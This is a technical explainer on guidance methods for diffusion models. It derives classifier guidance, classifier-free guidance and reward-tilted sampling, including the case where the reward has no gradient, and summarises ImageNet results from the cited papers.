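# Classifier guidance, classifier-free guidance and reward-steered diffusion sampling when the reward cannot be differentiated

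## Diffusion sampling and the reward-tilted target

A diffusion model learns from a collection of examples and produces new ones that resemble them. It starts with random noise and removes the noise a little at a time until an image, a stretch of audio or a protein structure is left. Users tend to want something more specific than a typical sample, such as an image of one breed of dog or a protein that binds strongly to a given molecule. Guidance changes the denoising steps so that the results come closer to what the user wants. This goal is expressed as a reward, a function r that assigns a score to each finished sample.

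The best-known guidance methods need the gradient of the reward, the direction in which a small change to every pixel or coordinate would raise the score fastest. Many rewards have no usable gradient. A count of the notes in a piece of music jumps from one whole number to the next and is flat in between, and a docking program, which simulates how a molecule fits a protein, typically returns a number with no derivative. An ideal guidance method would compute the same quantity whether or not the reward has a gradient, and knowing what that quantity is makes it easier to see what to do when there is no gradient.

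### Adding noise and taking it away

Write x_0 for a clean sample, for instance an image as a long list of pixel values. A fixed forward process mixes x_0 with Gaussian noise in T small steps, and x_t is the noisy version after t of them. There is no need to run the steps one by one. Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, the paper that first got high-quality images out of the method, jump straight to any step with the formula

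x_t = √ᾱ_t x_0 + √(1−ᾱ_t) ε

where ε is standard Gaussian noise. The number ᾱ_t is the signal fraction, the share of the variance of x_t that comes from the clean sample (for data scaled to unit variance). If step t adds noise of variance β_t, then ᾱ_t is the product of (1−β_s) over all steps s up to t. Ho and colleagues used T = 1000 steps, with β_t rising evenly from 0.0001 to 0.02. That leaves a signal fraction of about 0.00004 at the end, so x_T is noise for all practical purposes.

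Training consists of drawing an example x_0, a random step t and some noise ε, forming x_t, and adjusting a neural network so that its output ε̂(x_t) comes close to ε in squared error. Solving the noising formula for x_0 turns the estimated noise into a predicted clean sample:

x̂_0(x_t) = (x_t − √(1−ᾱ_t) ε̂(x_t)) / √ᾱ_t

At any step t, the squared error in the clean sample equals the squared error in the noise times (1−ᾱ_t)/ᾱ_t, so minimising one minimises the other. This equivalence also appears in *A Theoretical Perspective on DDPM* (2026).

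*The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025) shows that the ideal denoiser under squared error returns E[x_0 | x_t], the mean of all the clean samples that could lie behind x_t, each weighted by its probability given x_t. If x_t is a badly noised digit that could be a 3 or an 8, then x̂_0(x_t) is a grey overlay of the two. The prediction looks like something the model would produce only when little noise remains.

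### The score and Tweedie's formula

Let p_t be the probability density of noisy data at step t. Its score, ∇ log p_t(x_t), is the gradient of the log density with respect to x_t, and it points towards more probable noisy data. Song, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2020) showed in *Score-Based Generative Modeling through Stochastic Differential Equations* that the score at every noise level is all one needs to know about the data to reverse the noising process and turn noise into samples.

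A denoiser already contains the score. The link is Tweedie's formula, an older result from statistics, which in the present notation reads

x̂_0(x_t) = (x_t + (1−ᾱ_t) ∇ log p_t(x_t)) / √ᾱ_t

Given a fixed clean sample x_0, x_t is Gaussian, and the gradient of its log density is (√ᾱ_t x_0 − x_t)/(1−ᾱ_t). The score is the average of this gradient over the clean samples compatible with x_t. Averaging replaces x_0 by its mean x̂_0(x_t), and rearranging gives the formula. Combining the formula with the earlier expression for x̂_0 gives ε̂(x_t) = −√(1−ᾱ_t) ∇ log p_t(x_t), so the estimated noise, the predicted clean sample and the score can all be computed from the same network output.

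That output gives the mean of the possible clean samples but not their spread. In principle, the spread can be recovered with a companion formula for the covariance, which Lai and colleagues give, but this requires second derivatives of log p_t, which means differentiating the network.

### One random step and one deterministic step

Sampling runs from t = T down to 0. The step of Ho and colleagues, known as DDPM after their paper, is random:

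x_{t−1} = (x_t − β_t ε̂(x_t) / √(1−ᾱ_t)) / √(1−β_t) + σ_t z

Here z is fresh Gaussian noise. The first term removes a little of the estimated noise, and the second adds some randomness back. "Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models" reports similar results with the variance σ_t² set to β_t and to the smaller value β_t(1−ᾱ_{t−1})/(1−ᾱ_t). The first term also equals a weighted sum of x_t and x̂_0(x_t), with the weight shifting toward x̂_0 as t falls.

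A thousand sequential network calls per sample is slow. Song, Meng and Ermon (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models*, put the time for 50,000 tiny 32-by-32 images at around 20 hours on a single graphics card. Their alternative, DDIM, uses the same trained network with no added noise:

x_{t−1} = √ᾱ_{t−1} x̂_0(x_t) + √(1−ᾱ_{t−1}) ε̂(x_t)

The DDIM update predicts the clean sample, then mixes the estimated noise back in at the next lower noise level. The same formula works for larger jumps, so a sampler can skip most of the steps. "Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models" reports high-quality samples 10 to 50 times faster than with DDPM. However, this update is deterministic, so a given x_t has exactly one successor. Methods that steer by comparing several possible next states need the randomness of DDPM, which gives a different successor on every draw.

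### What steering should aim for

Call the pretrained model before any steering the base model, and let p(x_0) be the distribution of its samples. Picking the x_0 with the highest reward and ignoring p would be a poor aim, because the highest-scoring object is often nothing like real data. The usual target is instead the tilted distribution

p_λ(x_0) = p(x_0) exp(λ r(x_0)) / Z

where λ ≥ 0 sets how strongly the reward counts and Z is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. Suppose the base model produces plain samples with reward 0 nine times in ten and special samples with reward 1 otherwise. Tilting with λ = 2 multiplies the weight of the special ones by exp(2) ≈ 7.4, which raises their share from 10% to about 45%. With λ = 5 the share is about 94%. An object to which the base model gives probability zero keeps probability zero, whatever its reward.

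The exponential form is not arbitrary. Consider all distributions q over samples and look for the one that maximises

E_q[r(x_0)] − (1/λ) KL(q ‖ p)

for λ > 0. The KL divergence KL(q ‖ p) is the average of log(q/p) over samples from q. It measures how far q has moved from p, and it is zero only when the two are equal. So the objective is expected reward minus a charge for leaving the base model. Substituting r(x_0) = (1/λ) log(Z p_λ(x_0)/p(x_0)), which is the definition of p_λ solved for r, turns the objective into

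(1/λ) log Z − (1/λ) KL(q ‖ p_λ)

The first term does not depend on q, and the second reaches its maximum of zero exactly when q = p_λ. Uehara, Zhao and colleagues (2025) build their tutorial, *Inference-Time Alignment in Diffusion Models with Reward-Guided Generation*, on this objective and describe its two terms as reward and naturalness. In their main application, protein design, the naturalness term keeps the output looking like a protein.

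The KL term measures naturalness only relative to the base model. If the reward is an imperfect proxy, p_λ will give extra probability to samples whose reward is erroneously high, and more so as λ grows. Sampling exactly from p_λ would not fix this.

### The soft value and the ideal step

The reward applies to finished samples, while a sampler has to make its choices among noisy ones. What it needs is a measure of how promising a noisy state is. The right measure is the soft value

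V_t(x_t) = log E[exp(λ r(x_0)) | x_t]

where the expectation runs over all the clean samples that the base model could still reach from x_t. At t = 0 it equals λ r(x_0). It is not the same as λ times the expected reward. In the example above, a state with a one-in-ten chance of ending as a special sample has, at λ = 2, a soft value of log(0.9 + 0.1 × 7.4) ≈ 0.49, against 0.2 for λ times the expected reward. The exponential gives extra credit for a small chance of something good.

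Soft values at neighbouring steps fit together. Averaging exp(V_{t−1}(x_{t−1})) over the base model's possible next states gives exp(V_t(x_t)), because both are averages of exp(λ r(x_0)) over the same futures. The ideal steered step is then

p_λ(x_{t−1} | x_t) = p(x_{t−1} | x_t) exp(V_{t−1}(x_{t−1})) / exp(V_t(x_t))

Each step multiplies the base model's probability of each possible new state by exp(V) at that state, and the denominator normalises the result. When these step probabilities are multiplied along a path from x_T to x_0, each exp(V) in a numerator cancels with the same factor in the next denominator. This leaves the base probability of the steps times exp(λ r(x_0)) / exp(V_T(x_T)). If the starting noise is drawn with probability proportional to p(x_T) exp(V_T(x_T)), the last denominator also cancels and the path ends in a sample from p_λ. In practice, samplers start from ordinary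 noise. This introduces little error because x_T contains almost no information about x_0, so V_T is nearly constant.

In reinforcement learning, this step is called the soft optimal policy, and statisticians call exp(V_t) a twisting function. Wu, Trippe and colleagues (2023) take the statistical approach in *Practical and Asymptotically Exact Conditional Sampling in Diffusion Models*, and point out that with exact twisting functions, a single run of the sampler would yield an exact sample.

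### Where the gradient comes in

Nothing so far has used a gradient. It enters when the steps are small. Uehara and colleagues give the argument: a small base step is a narrow Gaussian with variance σ_t², and over so short a distance V is close to a straight line with slope ∇V_t(x_t). Multiplying a Gaussian by the exponential of a linear function leaves a Gaussian of the same width and moves its mean by σ_t² ∇V_t(x_t). As the steps shrink to zero the approximation becomes exact, and steering amounts to replacing the score by

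∇ log p_t(x_t) + ∇V_t(x_t)

This is called the Doob transform in probability theory. Some error remains when the number of steps is finite, and it grows when V curves sharply within a step.

It would be natural to conclude that ∇V_t does not exist when r has no gradient. It does exist. V_t averages over clean samples, and the probabilities in that average vary smoothly with x_t because the noise is Gaussian, so even a reward that counts notes has a smooth soft value at every t above zero. Tweedie's formula makes this concrete. Applying it once to the tilted distribution and once to the base model, and subtracting, gives

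∇V_t(x_t) = (√ᾱ_t / (1−ᾱ_t)) × (E_λ[x_0 | x_t] − x̂_0(x_t))

where E_λ[x_0 | x_t] is the mean clean sample after weighting each possibility by exp(λ r(x_0)). The ideal push runs from the average outcome towards the reward-weighted average outcome, and r appears only through its values. *Symbolic Music Generation with Non-Differentiable Rule Guided Diffusion* (2024) reaches a similar expression from control theory, with the ideal push as a reward-weighted average of the sampler's own random increments.

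### Labels as a special case

Conditioning on a label, such as asking an image model for a dog, fits the same scheme. Let y be the label, take r(x_0) = log p(y | x_0), the log probability that a classifier gives to y for a clean image, and set λ = 1. Then exp(r) is just p(y | x_0), and by Bayes' rule the tilted distribution p(x_0) p(y | x_0) / Z is p(x_0 | y), the distribution of images with that label. The soft value becomes

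V_t(x_t) = log E[p(y | x_0) | x_t] = log p(y | x_t)

which is the log probability of the label given the noisy image. The steered score is ∇ log p_t(x_t) + ∇ log p(y | x_t), the form that Song and colleagues had already used in their paper on stochastic differential equations. Label conditioning is a friendly case, though, since one can train a classifier directly on noisy images and differentiate it.

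### Why nobody can compute the soft value exactly

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Derivative-Free Guidance in Continuous and Discrete Diffusion Models with Soft Value-Based Decoding*, name two obstacles to taking the ideal step. The first is normalisation, which would require evaluating V_{t−1} at every possible next state even if V_{t−1} were known. The more fundamental obstacle is that V_{t−1} is unknown, because it is an average over everything a noisy state could become, and generating those outcomes requires running the base model's remaining steps.

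Estimating soft values by brute force means finishing trial samples from every state along a path. With 1000 steps, even one trial per state raises the number of network calls from a thousand to about half a million, and one trial is far too few. Suppose one continuation in a thousand has λ r = 10 and the rest have 0. The true soft value is about 3.1, nearly all of it due to the rare success, but a batch of 100 continuations will miss that success about nine times in ten, giving an estimate of 0.

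Every practical method therefore replaces V_t with something easier to compute. Some use a classifier trained on noisy images, and others score the predicted clean sample with λ r(x̂_0(x_t)), which takes a single network call. Wu and colleagues note that this second estimate gets more accurate as t falls and the possible outcomes concentrate around their mean. Early in sampling, the prediction can be a grey overlay of a 3 and an 8, and the reward is computed on that overlay. Particle methods carry many partial samples and use rough value estimates to decide which ones to keep. Methods that steer by differentiating λ r(x̂_0(x_t)) need the gradient of r, while methods that compare its value at several candidate states only need to evaluate r, so they can handle rewards that cannot be differentiated.

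## Classifier guidance

Song and colleagues generated small images of a chosen class by adding a classifier's gradient to the score. Dhariwal and Nichol (2021) later applied the idea to ImageNet, a large photo collection with 1,000 class labels, and added a multiplier for the gradient. Their paper, *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis*, introduced the name "classifier guidance". Most later guidance methods extend their method or try to avoid its drawbacks.

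At the time, the sharpest images came from GANs (generative adversarial networks), which train an image generator against a second network trained to distinguish its output from real data. GANs could trade variety for quality by drawing the input noise from a narrower range, which made the images more alike but individually better. Diffusion models had no equivalent control. Dhariwal and Nichol tried shrinking the random noise at each step, and also scaling up the score, but both gave blurry images, whereas using the classifier gradient successfully traded variety for quality.

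### Training the classifier on noisy images

Ordinary image classifiers are trained on clean photographs, but guided sampling requires a gradient at every noise level. Dhariwal and Nichol therefore trained their own classifier by adding the noise of a random step t to each labelled image and having the network predict the label from x_t and t. The network was the downsampling half of their diffusion architecture, with 54 million parameters compared with 554 million for the diffusion model at 256×256 pixels.

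The classifier was trained with cross-entropy loss, the average of −log of the probability it assigns to the correct label. A noisy image that could have come from several classes appears in training with each of their labels, in proportion to how likely each is, so the loss is lowest when the network outputs exactly p(y | x_t). The log of this probability is the soft value for the label. Classifier guidance therefore learns the soft value from data before sampling, and one pass through the classifier estimates it.

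Classifier guidance does not work well when the classifier is trained without noise. *Diffusion Classifier Guidance for Non-robust Classifiers* (2025) compared classifiers trained with and without added noise on photos of faces and sports balls. Those trained on clean images lost much of their accuracy on noisy ones, and their guidance gradients became unstable.

### Deriving the shift

With a label y as the target, the ideal steered step becomes

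p(x_{t−1} | x_t, y) ∝ p(x_{t−1} | x_t) p(y | x_{t−1})

The base step is Gaussian. Call its mean μ and its covariance Σ, so that up to a constant

log p(x_{t−1} | x_t) = −½ (x_{t−1} − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x_{t−1} − μ)

The classifier term has no such convenient form. Dhariwal and Nichol, following earlier work by Sohl-Dickstein and others, replace it by its first-order Taylor expansion around μ:

log p(y | x_{t−1}) ≈ log p(y | μ) + (x_{t−1} − μ)ᵀ g

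where g is the gradient of log p(y | x) at x = μ. Adding the two expressions and completing the square gives

−½ (x_{t−1} − μ − Σg)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x_{t−1} − μ − Σg) + constant

This is the log of a Gaussian with covariance Σ and mean μ + Σg, so the sampler runs the usual random step with a shifted mean:

x_{t−1} ~ N(μ + s Σ ∇ log p(y | x_t), Σ)

The factor s is the multiplier, and the derivation corresponds to s = 1. The published algorithm differs slightly from the derivation because it takes the gradient at the current state x_t rather than at μ. The two points get closer as the steps shrink.

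The expansion assumes that log p(y | x) is nearly linear across the width of one step. In one dimension, if log p(y | x) has second derivative −c, with c > 0, the exact product has mean shift σ²g/(1 + cσ²), and the linear formula overshoots it by a fraction cσ². For c = 5 and a step variance of 0.02, the largest in the original DDPM schedule, the overshoot is 10%. Merging four such steps into one, as when a sampler takes 250 steps instead of 1000, raises the overshoot to close to 40%. However, the largest steps come at high noise, where p(y | x_t) changes slowly and c is small.

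### The DDIM version

A deterministic DDIM step has no Gaussian whose mean could move, so the derivation does not apply to it. Dhariwal and Nichol go through the score instead. The predicted noise is the score times −√(1−ᾱ_t), so adding s ∇ log p(y | x_t) to the score amounts to using

ε̃(x_t) = ε̂(x_t) − s √(1−ᾱ_t) ∇ log p(y | x_t)

in place of ε̂(x_t) throughout the DDIM update. (The published algorithm lists s as an input but leaves it out of this formula.) The predicted clean sample then moves by s (1−ᾱ_t)/√ᾱ_t times the gradient, a large correction early in sampling and a tiny one near the end.

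### What the scale does

Multiplying the gradient by s is the same as raising the classifier's probability to the power s, because s ∇ log p(y | x) = ∇ log p(y | x)^s. So s corresponds to λ in the tilted distribution. If the classifier gives two images probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5, the tilt weights the first 1.8 times as heavily as the second at s = 1, and about 357 times as heavily at s = 10. A large s therefore concentrates the samples on images for which p(y | x) is close to 1. This identity alone does not show that the sampler draws from a distribution proportional to p(x) p(y | x)^s.

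In theory, s = 1 is the correct value for an unconditional base model, which is trained without labels. But Dhariwal and Nichol found that with this scale, the finished images did not look like the intended class, even though the classifier gave that class a probability of around 50%. With a larger scale, the probability rose to nearly 100% and the images began to match the class. For example, when the intended class was Pembroke Welsh corgi, s = 1 did not produce convincing images, while s = 10 produced recognisable corgis.

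The best guidance scale varied with image size and sampler, so users have to find it by trial. With 250 stochastic sampling steps, it was 0.5 at 128×128 pixels, 1 at 256×256 and 4 at 512×512. With 25 DDIM steps, it was higher at every size, reaching 9 at 512×512.

### Results on ImageNet

Three measures recur in this literature:

- FID (Fréchet Inception distance) measures how far a set of generated images is from a set of real ones in the feature space of Inception-V3, an ImageNet classifier. Lower is better.
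- Precision is the share of generated images that fall within the region of feature space that real images occupy, and stands for quality.
- Recall is the share of real images that fall within the region that generated images occupy, and stands for diversity.

Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues (2022), in *The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance*, spell out the FID calculation. It fits one Gaussian to the 2,048 features of the real images and another to those of the generated images, with means μ_r and μ_g and covariances Σ_r and Σ_g, and computes

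FID = ‖μ_r − μ_g‖² + Tr(Σ_r + Σ_g − 2(Σ_r Σ_g)^{1/2})

An older measure, the Inception score, is high when the same network assigns each image confidently to one class and the images together cover many classes. It does not measure variety within a class.

Dhariwal and Nichol tested both an unconditional model and a conditional one, which receives the label as an input during training and sampling. These are their results at 256×256 pixels:

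| Base model | Scale s | FID | Inception score | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconditional | no guidance | 26.21 | 39.70 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| Unconditional | 1 | 33.03 | 32.92 | 0.56 | 0.65 |
| Unconditional | 10 | 12.00 | 95.41 | 0.76 | 0.44 |
| Conditional | no guidance | 10.94 | 100.98 | 0.69 | 0.63 |
| Conditional | 1 | 4.59 | 186.70 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| Conditional | 10 | 9.11 | 283.92 | 0.88 | 0.32 |

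The main result was an FID of 4.59, compared with 6.95 for BigGAN-deep, the best GAN in the comparison. Recall was also higher, at 0.52 compared with 0.28. Raising the guidance scale to 10 increased precision further but reduced variety so much that FID doubled.

The second row is harder to explain. With a perfect classifier and perfect scores, guiding the unconditional model at s = 1 would give the same distribution as the conditional model without guidance, so their FIDs should agree, but they are 33.03 and 10.94 respectively. *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* (Ho and Salimans, 2022) points out that, in general, guiding an unconditional model with weight w + 1 should be equivalent to guiding a conditional one with weight w. Yet the conditional model gave the best results. The gap cannot be attributed to the classifier alone, because the two diffusion models also have errors, but it shows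 that practice differs considerably from theory even for class labels.

Guidance also helps the conditional model, improving its FID from 10.94 to 4.59. A perfect conditional model would already match the real images, and any further tilt would make its FID worse. The improvement must therefore come from suppressing bad images that the imperfect model produces too often.

Newer models have since surpassed these scores. *The Fault in Our Metrics* (2026) compares recent ImageNet models with FIDs between 1.24 and 2.09, and finds that in this range a lower FID no longer reliably indicates a better model. The drop from 10.94 to 4.59 is far larger than the differences between those models' FIDs.

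### Accurate classifiers with bad gradients

A classifier is trained to predict correct probabilities, but the sampler uses only its gradient, which can be wrong even when the probabilities are nearly correct. Sahu, Banerjee and Wu (2026), in *Provably Reliable Classifier Guidance via Cross-Entropy Control*, construct an example by multiplying the true p(y | x) by 1 + δ sin(n x_1), where x_1 is the first coordinate. A small δ barely changes the predicted probability, but the added ripples have a slope of about δn, which is large when n is large enough.

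They tested this on a 50-dimensional toy problem with δ = 1/n. As n went from 10 to 1000, the KL divergence between true and predicted label probabilities fell from about 0.002 to 0.0000002, while the mean squared error of the gradient stayed at about 0.34. With δ = 1/√n, the predictions also improved, but the gradient error grew from about 4 to 300.

Sahu and colleagues prove that if the classifier and the true label probabilities both meet certain smoothness conditions, a KL divergence of ε² between them limits the squared gradient error to roughly dε, where d is the number of dimensions. The dependence on ε is the best possible in general, so making this bound ten times smaller requires a KL divergence a hundred times smaller. They acknowledge that typical deep networks may not meet all the conditions.

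Still, smoothness seems to matter in real networks. Sahu and colleagues trained two classifiers on noisy images of handwritten digits, differing only in whether their activation functions were smooth or had kinks. The smooth classifier was only slightly more accurate (86.7% against 86.1%), but an independent classifier recognised the intended digit more often in the images it guided.

### The adversarial objection

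An adversarial attack makes a tiny change to an image that causes a classifier to give the wrong answer, though a person sees no difference. The standard way to find such a change is to follow the classifier's gradient. Ho and Salimans observe that classifier guidance also follows a classifier's gradient, at every step. Guidance may therefore produce images that are partly good at fooling classifiers. This would also be a problem for evaluation, since FID and the Inception score both depend on an ImageNet classifier. That classifier differs from the one used for guidance, but it was trained on the same photographs and labels.

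FID can improve even when image quality does not. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues generated 250,000 faces with a GAN and selected 50,000 of them to minimise FID. The score fell from 5.30 to 1.78, with no clear visible improvement. When they recomputed the distance with features from CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions, it fell by only 4.3%. They suspect that similar distortions arise when an ImageNet classifier is used during sampling, as in classifier guidance. Precision and recall normally use ImageNet features too, so they are not an independent check. *What FID Hides* (2026) reports a more extreme case, in which 512 images of visual noise were optimised to an FID of 24.7, lower than the 58.6 scored by 512 real photographs.

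The gains from guidance may still be real. Dhariwal and Nichol say they could raise the scale tenfold without producing adversarial examples, and their images for the corgi class did come to look like corgis. Ho and Salimans themselves later got a similar trade-off between FID and Inception score without a classifier, so gains of this kind do not require adversarial gradients, although such gradients could still have contributed to the gains from classifier guidance.

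Kawar, Ganz and Elad (2022), in *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance*, tested the worry more directly. They trained a noisy-image classifier on images altered to fool it, which makes its gradients follow features people can recognise. At 128×128 pixels, guidance with this classifier improved FID from 2.97 to 2.85 and precision from 0.78 to 0.82, but lowered recall from 0.59 to 0.56. Human raters compared pairs of images made from the same noise and label, and preferred the new classifier's image in 61.5% of pairs and the original classifier's in 31.5%.

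So images guided by the ordinary classifier were visibly worse than they could have been, a difference that hardly showed up in FID. However, each classifier ran at its own best scale, 1 for the new one and 0.5 for the old, so some of the preference may reflect stronger guidance. The survey also compared two guided samplers with each other, so it doesn't show how much of the original improvement over unguided sampling was real.

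### A new classifier for every target

The classifier takes little compute to train compared with the diffusion model. For the 256×256 result, it accounted for 46 of Dhariwal and Nichol's 962 days of graphics-card time. Guidance also adds compute to sampling, because every denoising step requires backpropagation through the classifier (*General and Efficient Steering of Diffusion Models*, 2026).

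The main drawback of classifier guidance is that each new kind of target needs a classifier trained on its own labelled data across all noise levels. Ho and Salimans criticize the method for this, since it is generally impossible to plug in an existing classifier. Kawar and colleagues see an advantage in training the classifier separately, because one can add new classes without retraining the diffusion model and combine the gradients of several classes in a single image.

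Classifier guidance can work with a reward that has no gradient, because the sampler differentiates only the trained classifier and not the source of its training labels. Those labels could come from a person, a laboratory test or a program that only counts.

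## Classifier-free guidance and training with reward labels

Classifier guidance needs a second network that can classify noisy images. Ho and Salimans removed this requirement with classifier-free guidance, which runs the diffusion model twice at each step, once with the label and once without, and uses the difference between the two predictions as the guiding direction. The method has since become a default technique in image generation. It also works for rewards that have no gradient, as long as someone can score the training data in advance.

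### One network, with and without the label

A conditional diffusion model receives the label c as an extra input, so its noise prediction is ε̂(x_t, c). Classifier-free guidance changes one line of the training code to replace each example's label, with a fixed probability, by a null label ∅ that means "no label given". An example labeled ∅ could belong to any class, so the same network minimizes squared error on these examples by learning the unconditional prediction alongside the conditional one.

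On 64×64 ImageNet, Ho and Salimans dropped the label 10%, 20% or 50% of the time. Rates of 10% and 20% worked about equally well, and 50% gave a worse trade-off between FID and Inception score. The typical range is still 10–20%, according to *Generative Models* (2026).

At each sampling step, the sampler combines the two predictions:

ε̃(x_t) = ε̂(x_t, ∅) + γ (ε̂(x_t, c) − ε̂(x_t, ∅))

The result replaces ε̂(x_t) in the DDPM or DDIM update. The guidance scale γ sets how strongly the label affects sampling. At γ = 0 the sampler ignores the label, at γ = 1 it samples from the conditional model, and above 1 it extrapolates past the conditional prediction. For example, if the unconditional prediction for one pixel is 0.2 and the conditional one is 0.5, then γ = 3 gives 0.2 + 3(0.5 − 0.2) = 1.1. Ho and Salimans write the same formula as (1 + w) ε̂(x_t, c) − w ε̂(x_t, ∅), so γ = 1 + w.

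### The implicit classifier

The formula comes from Bayes' rule, p(c | x_t) = p(x_t | c) p(c) / p(x_t). Since p(c) does not depend on x_t, taking logs and gradients gives

∇ log p(c | x_t) = ∇ log p(x_t | c) − ∇ log p(x_t)

So the ratio p(x_t | c) / p(x_t) acts as an implicit classifier, and its gradient is the difference between two scores. Each score is the matching noise prediction divided by −√(1−ᾱ_t), which makes the gradient

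∇ log p(c | x_t) = −(ε̂(x_t, c) − ε̂(x_t, ∅)) / √(1−ᾱ_t)

Classifier guidance with DDIM uses the noise prediction ε̂(x_t) − s √(1−ᾱ_t) ∇ log p(c | x_t). If we take ε̂(x_t) to be the unconditional prediction, set s = γ and substitute the gradient, the square roots cancel and we get the sampling formula for classifier-free guidance.

Classifier-free guidance needs no derivative because it can compute the push towards a label from two predictions of the clean sample. Given the label c, the network predicts the average of the clean samples of class c that could have produced x_t, and without the label it predicts the average over all classes. The ideal push towards a reward runs from the average clean sample to the reward-weighted average, and for a label these are exactly the two averages the network learns. Classifier-free guidance subtracts the prediction without the label from the prediction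 with it, while classifier guidance gets the push by differentiating a classifier.

### Why the difference need not be a gradient

With exact scores, the difference would be the gradient of log p(c | x_t). A trained network only approximates the scores, and its output need not be the gradient of any function. For a vector field to be a gradient, the rate at which component i changes with x_j must equal the rate at which component j changes with x_i. Ordinary networks do not guarantee this. For example, the field (−x_2, x_1) does not meet this condition. Its arrows circle the origin, so if it were the gradient of a function, that function would increase all the way around the circle and still return to its starting value, which is impossible.

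Ho and Salimans conclude that their sampler cannot be performing a gradient-based attack on a classifier. This is strictly true, since the guidance steps are not in general the gradient of any classifier. But they also write that the steps "do not resemble classifier gradients at all", which does not follow. If the network is accurate, the difference between its conditional and unconditional score estimates will be close to the gradient of the true log p(c | x_t).

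A better reason to trust the difference is that training a denoiser penalises errors in the noise prediction, and hence in the score, which the sampler uses. An accurate classifier can still have a bad gradient. Still, Ho and Salimans cite earlier work in which classifiers derived from generative models generally did worse than classifiers trained directly, so the case for the method is mostly experimental.

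### Results on ImageNet

Ho and Salimans measured the effect of the guidance scale on a 128×128 model with 256 sampling steps:

| Guidance scale γ | FID | Inception score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no guidance) | 7.27 | 82.45 |
| 1.1 | 4.53 | 106.12 |
| 1.3 | 2.43 | 158.47 |
| 1.5 | 2.98 | 207.98 |
| 2 | 7.86 | 297.98 |
| 3 | 15.93 | 377.37 |
| 5 | 21.53 | 421.03 |

The Inception score keeps rising with γ, but FID is best at γ = 1.3 and by γ = 2 is worse than with no guidance. (Ho and Salimans write that FID decreases with more guidance beyond its best value, but their tables show it increasing.) Of the two scores, only FID penalises the loss of variety within each class. The strongly guided images also had oversaturated colours. The best FID, 2.43, beat the 2.97 that Dhariwal and Nichol reached with classifier guidance at this image size.

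*Scalable Diffusion Models with Transformers* (Peebles and Xie, 2022) introduced DiT, a diffusion model that uses a transformer network and works on a compressed version of the image. At 256×256 pixels, classifier-free guidance lowered its FID from 9.62 to 3.22 at scale 1.25 and to 2.27 at scale 1.5, the best result at the time. At scale 1.5, guidance also raised the Inception score from 121.5 to 278.2 but reduced recall from 0.67 to 0.57.

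These scales are not directly comparable with other models', because Peebles and Xie guided only three of the four channels of the compressed image. Guiding all four at a scale of 1.375 gave a similar FID of 2.20. They used much larger scales of 4 and 6 for the sample images in their appendix, so the scale with the best FID is not necessarily the one people choose for individual images.

Newer models gain less from guidance. *Diffusion Transformers with Representation Autoencoders* (2025) reports an FID of 1.51 without guidance and 1.13 with it. This fits the idea that guidance mainly suppresses an imperfect model's bad images, since a better model produces fewer of them.

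### Two passes per step, or one

Running the network twice doubles the computation in each sampling step. A classifier can be much smaller than a diffusion model, so classifier guidance may be faster. Ho and Salimans consider it fair to compare their sampler at 128 steps with the classifier-guided one at about 256. In that comparison, their best FID was 3.02, slightly worse than the classifier-guided sampler's 2.97.

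Building guidance into training can avoid the second pass. *Visual Generation Without Guidance* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) keeps the usual training objective but changes how the conditional model is parameterised, so that one pass gives the guided prediction. Across five image models, this method matched or improved on the FID of classifier-free guidance with half the sampling compute.

The model in *Generative Modeling via Drifting* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) generates an image in a single network pass, without denoising steps. During training, real images of the requested class attract the generated ones, and other generated images repel them. The two forces balance when the generated and real distributions match.

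To add guidance, Deng and colleagues mix real images from all classes into the repelling set. Let m be the share of these images, q(x | c) the generator's distribution and p(x) the distribution of all real images. Training then aims for (1 − m) q(x | c) + m p(x) = p(x | c), or equivalently

q(x | c) = α p(x | c) − (α − 1) p(x), with α = 1/(1 − m)

The weights have the same form as in classifier-free guidance, but they apply to probability densities rather than scores. For α above 1, the right-hand side can be negative where images of class c are rare, so the generator can only approximate this target. The generator receives α as an input, so users can choose the guidance strength after training. The best FID, 1.54, came at α = 1, where there is no guidance. As with ordinary guidance, changing α trades FID against the Inception score.

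### From class labels to reward labels

The condition c can be something other than a class. For example, one can score every training example with a reward r, use the score as its label, train with label dropping, and then guide sampling towards a high score. The reward does not need to be differentiable, because training uses only its value and sampling does not evaluate it.

The rule for turning scores into labels determines what the model learns. If the label marks every example above a threshold, conditional sampling gives the base distribution restricted to those examples. Random labels can target the tilted distribution instead. If r is never larger than r_max and each example is marked "good" with probability exp(λ (r(x_0) − r_max)), then by Bayes' rule the good examples follow p(x_0) exp(λ r(x_0)) / Z. A perfect conditional model would therefore sample from the tilted distribution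 at γ = 1. The value of λ is fixed when the labels are made.

In *MIRO*, Dufour, Degeorge and colleagues (2025) applied reward labels to text-to-image generation. They scored 16 million images with seven reward models, covering qualities such as aesthetics, human preference and agreement with the caption. They sorted the scores into bins and trained a small model (0.36 billion parameters) with the bins as labels. Their sampling formula contrasts the prediction for the highest scores with the prediction for the lowest scores, which replaces the unlabelled prediction used in ordinary guidance.

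The average aesthetic score rose from 5.18 to 6.28 compared with the same model trained without reward labels. The score on GenEval, which tests whether images show the right objects, numbers, colours and positions, rose from 52 to 57. A single image from the model trained with reward labels had a higher aesthetic score than the best of 128 images from the model trained without them. Training with reward labels therefore greatly reduced the number of samples needed to get a high aesthetic score, though that score was also one of the training labels.

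Avoiding the reward's gradient did not prevent over-optimisation. When Dufour and colleagues trained a model on aesthetic labels alone, its aesthetic score reached 6.65 but its GenEval score fell to 33. If the model is trained on all seven labels, users can correct such an imbalance at sampling time. In a version trained partly on synthetic captions, requesting a more moderate aesthetic score raised GenEval from 68 to 75 and lowered the measured aesthetic score from 6.28 to 5.24.

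All seven rewards are neural networks, so this experiment does not test the method on a reward without a gradient. The evidence on such rewards comes mainly from robotics.

### Guidance as policy improvement

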